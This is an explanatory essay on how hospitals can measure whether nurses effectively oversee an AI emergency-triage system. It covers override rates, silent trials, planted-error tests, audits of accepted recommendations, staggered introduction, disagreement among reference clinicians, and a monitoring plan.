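Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, advises that an override rate below 5% could indicate automation bias. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* gives the same figure but adds that the AI may just be very accurate. In the example department, a perfect reviewer would override seven of 240 recommendations, or 2.9%, so this threshold would flag her. It would not flag a nurse who changed every tenth triage level without looking at the patient, because her override rate would be 10%.

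The right override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, so no single percentage can work for every system. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. A high rate is weak evidence that the oversight works, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

Asking nurses how carefully they check has similar limits. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who wrote programs with AI agents, distinguishes perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did, such as running extra tests) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed a planted defect). A staff survey measures perceived oversight, and a log measures behavioural oversight. To measure effective oversight, a department needs cases where it knows the AI is wrong.

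Regulators may accept a checklist instead of an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. These items are easy to verify but don't show that anyone catches errors. Experiments do show whether reviewers catch them, but they take time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and testing where it leaves doubt. In triage it will nearly always leave doubt, because a nurse can meet every item and still overlook a patient who is grey and sweating.

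### Silent running before launch

The silent trial used to list the AI's likely errors also provides baselines for how often the AI is wrong in this department and how well the nurses triage without it. If the department doesn't measure the nurses' performance before launch, it won't be able to tell later whether the nurses and the AI together do better than the nurses did alone.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system that first ran silently, with its output hidden from radiologists. The team used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. But a silent trial can't show how staff will react to a recommendation. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly argues that silent running in laboratories can test accuracy and technical reliability but can't directly establish that the software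 saves pathologists time.

No formal guidance exists for silent trials in healthcare, according to research cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. A hospital should therefore write down in advance how long the trial will last, what counts as an error and what result would stop the launch.

### Planted errors

Before launch and periodically afterwards, the department can test nurses on past or invented cases, with some of the AI's recommendations deliberately made wrong. The nurses use a training copy of the screen and have the usual four minutes per patient. Most recommendations should be right, so that the test measures how often nurses override correct recommendations as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

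A test based only on text would leave out the nurse's main advantage, seeing the patient. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic set-up, in which intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed its data and prescribed treatment with AI recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. An experimenter played the bedside nurse. The researchers first tried the six cases on other doctors, who agreed with the intended safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A triage department could use actors or short videos, and should check its intended answers in the same way.

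The number of planted errors depends on how precise the result has to be. If the true catch rate is about 70% and the department wants a 95% margin of ten percentage points either way, it needs:

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

A margin of five points would take four times as many, about 323. If each nurse answers several cases, the department needs even more, because answers from the same nurse tend to be similar.

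A test at the real error rate of 3% would take 2,700 cases, or 180 hours of nurses' time at four minutes per case. If one recommendation in five were wrong, 405 cases and 27 hours would be enough, but the results would probably overstate how many errors the nurses would normally catch, because people notice common errors more readily than rare ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* also used more planted errors than occur naturally, and it describes its results as a stress test of ability, not an estimate of everyday performance. A department should treat the catch rate from such a test as a probable upper limit.

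Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who did better on the tests were more likely to catch people sent to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a skill that matters outside the test.

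It took about 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test, gives the increase needed to go from 0.7 to 0.9:

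(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9

At that rate, each nurse would need to be tested on nearly 390 planted errors, which is more than any triage department could manage. A department should use these tests to judge the screen, the staffing and the software, but not to rank nurses.

Triage departments must not copy the airports' practice of planting threats in live work. The airport software immediately tells the screener whether the threat was real, and she then checks the bag again without it. A patient has no comparable protection if someone changes his correct level 2 to a 3 to see whether the nurse notices. If the department planted 81 such errors among real patients and nurses caught 70%, about 24 patients would wait at a level the hospital knew was wrong. An invented patient in the live queue is also dangerous, because a nurse may attend to him while a real patient waits. The training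 system should have no connection to the queue or to anyone's medical record.

Hospitals have used simulated patients to test their prescribing software. Healthcare Innovation's *Fine-Tuning an EHR ‘Flight Simulator’* reports that when 62 hospitals first tried one such test, their systems caught an average of 53% of the orders that would have killed a patient. Individual hospitals' systems caught between 10% and 82% of problematic orders, and results varied more between hospitals with the same vendor than between vendors. The test measured software, not reviewers, but it suggests that a hospital can't rely on results from another site with the same product.

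### Comparing first and final answers

If nurses enter a triage level before they see the AI's, the department can count on every shift how often they abandon an incorrect answer after correct advice, and how often they abandon a correct answer after incorrect advice. Ordinary agreement figures mix these changes with cases in which the nurse would have chosen the same level as the AI anyway. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, developed measures of influence that go beyond agreement and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. They found both automation bias and anchoring on one's own first answer.

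The department should report the results separately for right and wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants who read X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the average would look excellent:

0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8 ≈ +11.6 points

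That average would hide the harm from wrong advice, which was twice as large among students, at 9.6 points.

A nurse who knows the AI's answer is coming may put less effort into her own, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. The department can check for this by comparing her first answers with the levels she chose in the silent trial or on shifts without the AI.

### Auditing acceptances as well as overrides

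Many comparisons of staff with AI examine only disagreements. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study in Riyadh, researchers compared physicians' triage decisions with ChatGPT's and sent a case to a senior consultant only if the two differed. The consultant did not see either answer, which is good practice. But if the physician and ChatGPT made the same mistake, nobody found it, and those cases are the most important ones for a department that wants to measure oversight.

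Random checks of accepted levels can find them, though they give only a rough catch rate. Suppose nurses with Ana's results correct five errors a day and accept 228 levels, two of them wrong. Over 30 days they make 150 correct overrides. An auditor who checks ten acceptances a day should find two or three errors, each standing for about 23 in the full set. If chance turns up two, the estimated catch rate is 77%, and if it turns up five, the estimate is 57%:

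150 ÷ (150 + 2 × 22.8) ≈ 77%

150 ÷ (150 + 5 × 22.8) ≈ 57%

The true figure is 71%. The audit is better at showing which kinds of error get through, and the department can use these to write new planted cases.

### Randomised or staggered introduction

None of these tests shows that patients do better. To show that, a hospital has to compare similar patients treated at the same time under different arrangements. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, another five-level scale. Complications occurred in 4.42% of the AI group and 10.25% of the Manchester group, and the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI.

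These differences are surprisingly large for a change in how a department sorts its patients, and I would want another hospital to repeat the result before I relied on it.

 The study also compared whole systems, so it can't show how much the nurses' review contributed.

A hospital group could test the review itself by introducing it in one department after another, in random order, and comparing those departments with the ones still waiting. This protects against the seasonal and staffing changes that could have affected Taylor and colleagues' before-and-after study. A hospital with one department could alternate two versions of the screen by week. Switching versions between patients would work badly, because nurses would carry habits from one to the other.

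If one screen has a catch rate of 50% and the other 70%, the hospital would need about 90 wrong recommendations for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The example department produces that many in 13 days, but the test would take longer if staff couldn't identify every one. Detecting a difference in deaths would take far longer. Partly for such reasons, prospective studies in real clinical settings remain comparatively rare, as Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) found in their literature survey, *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*.

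### When clinicians disagree about the right answer

All these measures assume that someone knows the right triage level. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable that assumption can be. The researchers, who work for or with AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors people with chronic illnesses at home, tested its AI agent on 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners sorted the readings into four levels, from "emergency" to "not an issue", with three of them rating each reading.

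Two clinicians chose the same level 59.7% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 42.8% of the readings. When clinicians rated some readings a second time, they matched their earlier answers 75.8% of the time, with individual rates from 55% to 95%. The clinicians worked from summaries and typically took 7 to 28 seconds per reading, so clinicians who examine a patient may agree more often.

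Even a small amount of error in the reference answers can distort a catch rate, because right recommendations so greatly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose an auditor recognises all seven errors that Ana met, but also marks 3% of the 233 right recommendations as wrong:

233 × 0.03 ≈ 7

The audit now lists 14 errors, half of them imaginary. Ana corrected five of the real ones and, at her usual false override rate, would have changed about 0.2 of the others. Her measured catch rate falls from 71% to 37%:

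5.2 ÷ 14 ≈ 37%

Nothing about her work has changed. The department might retrain her, or redesign a screen that was working well, because of the auditor's mistakes.

A panel can reduce this problem. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

Comparing the AI with several clinicians instead of one helps less if they all lack the same fact, such as the patient's colour. The result also depends on how their answers are combined into a standard. AnsibleHealth's agent identified 88.5% of the readings that needed action within a day when the standard was the majority's answer, but 80.0% when it was the most urgent level that any of the three clinicians had chosen.

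Kim and colleagues also had two other physicians re-examine the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels above the majority. Each physician agreed with the original majority in only one or two cases, and after discussion they agreed with it in none. The original clinicians may have missed something, but the two physicians could see the agent's full reasoning when they decided, so they may have anchored on it. They also did not re-examine the 38 readings that the agent had rated too low, which would have been a better test of safety.

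Later outcomes can point to triage errors without relying on a panel's opinion. If a patient triaged at level 3 needs emergency surgery an hour later, the department should review the case. But some patients deteriorate without warning, and a correct upgrade can prevent the outcome that would have shown it was needed. So the department should use outcomes to find cases and a panel to judge them. The panel should see what the nurse could have known at triage, but not the AI's level or the outcome. If its members can't agree, the department should count the case as ambiguous and report the catch rate with and without such cases.

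### What laboratory measures leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. In the usual experiment, a clinician sees a case and a recommendation, and researchers record whether she accepts it. On a ward, she may follow part of the advice, or see it only after she has ordered the treatment. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might also lead her to run a test that reveals the real problem, but the usual experiment would count this as harm. Clinicians also find uses that the designers did not plan, such as showing a colleague the AI's explanation to justify a decision.

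They want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then study it in the most realistic setting possible, though they don't propose abandoning the older measures. Radiologists could write a diagnosis in free text, as they do at work, instead of ticking "accept". Researchers could simulate conversations between staff and patients, measure the clinician's wider goal as well as the AI's task, and let clinicians try working models early in the design. They also warn that results for an AI that gives a second opinion may not apply to one that sends alerts.

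The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment, and its argument fits some kinds of triage better than others. A desk nurse must choose one of five levels, so a catch rate describes part of her job, but it doesn't measure what she does next. If she accepts level 3 for the grey, sweating patient but orders a heart tracing at once and checks him again after ten minutes, he is much safer than his level suggests. The department should therefore also measure the time to key tests and how often nurses reassess waiting patients.

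### A monitoring plan

Reviewers' performance can change within a shift and over the life of a system. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes, and their decline then sped up. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes. The department should therefore keep testing nurses even when the system seems to work well.

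An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in some groups of patients. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested a language model on 10,030 emergency cases and found that it under-triaged 13.1% of them. It under-triaged 26.3% of patients with sudden neurological complaints and 67.1% of patients whose reference level was 1. It placed nearly all of the under-triaged level 1 patients one level too low.

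The table gives a small plan for the example department. The thresholds are proposals, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor and retire their models.

| Measure | Compare by | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels unreviewed after 30 minutes | Hour, arrivals per hour | Any on three days in a month | Add staff at those hours |
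| Catch rate on 81 planted errors, each quarter | Reviewer experience, kind of error | Below 60% | Change the screen or training, then test again |
| False override rate in the audit | Patient group, direction of change | Wrong reductions above 1% | Extend the second signature, examine the cases |
| AI's own under-triage rate | Complaint, age, language, software version | 1.5 times the rate in the silent trial | Adjust the cutoffs or return to the older version |
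| Under-triage after review | Shifts with and without AI | Higher with AI for two quarters | Withdraw the tool |

The 60% threshold allows for chance variation. If nurses catch fewer than 60% of the 81 planted errors, their true catch rate is unlikely to be 70% or more. The department would need another 81 planted errors for each group of nurses it wanted to measure with the same precision.

If the department makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm even when nothing is wrong. When a comparison crosses its threshold, a senior nurse should therefore read the cases before anyone changes the system. But if a fault puts patients in immediate danger, such as one patient's vital signs appearing in another's record, the shift leader should be able to turn off the recommendations at once. Nurses should practise working without them.

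### When to drop the review step

Sometimes the tests will show that the review adds nothing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who gets advice from an AI:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × H

Here h is the person's accuracy alone and a is the AI's. H is how often she takes right advice when her own answer was wrong, and F is how often she takes wrong advice when her own answer was right. Suppose a nurse who sorts written messages is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%. She takes 80% of the right advice that she needs and rejects 60% of the wrong advice:

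0.75 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.90

She corrects some of the AI's errors, but the final accuracy is the same as the AI's alone. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, so the department should also weigh missed emergencies more heavily, as in the comparison of Ana and Beth.

The case for dropping human review is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the software sees. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses working without AI were at least two levels away from the physicians' answer for 1.8% of children, compared with 0.7% for ChatGPT 4o and 5.0% for Grok 3. A reviewer might therefore introduce more errors this large than she removed when checking ChatGPT 4o, though she would have plenty to correct when checking Grok 3.

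Before dropping the review, the department should give nurses more time and a better screen, then test again with enough cases to rule out a worthwhile benefit. It should also check the law, because the EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of AI used in emergency triage. A hospital in the EU would have to make the review work or withdraw the tool. If nurses alone do better than nurses with the AI, the department should drop the AI rather than the review.

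Keeping a useless approval step is harmful. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to a decision process doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use that person to deflect accountability. If the department's nurses sign a total of 240 levels a day without improving any, they still take the blame for the seven that are wrong, and they lose time they could spend on patients in the waiting room.

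If an emergency desk dropped the step, a nurse would no longer approve each recommendation but would still examine patients and could raise anyone's triage level. A service that sorts written messages could start by dropping the step for one type of routine request, while still fully reviewing a random sample of those requests. It could bring the step back if reviewers found more missed emergencies in the sample than before.
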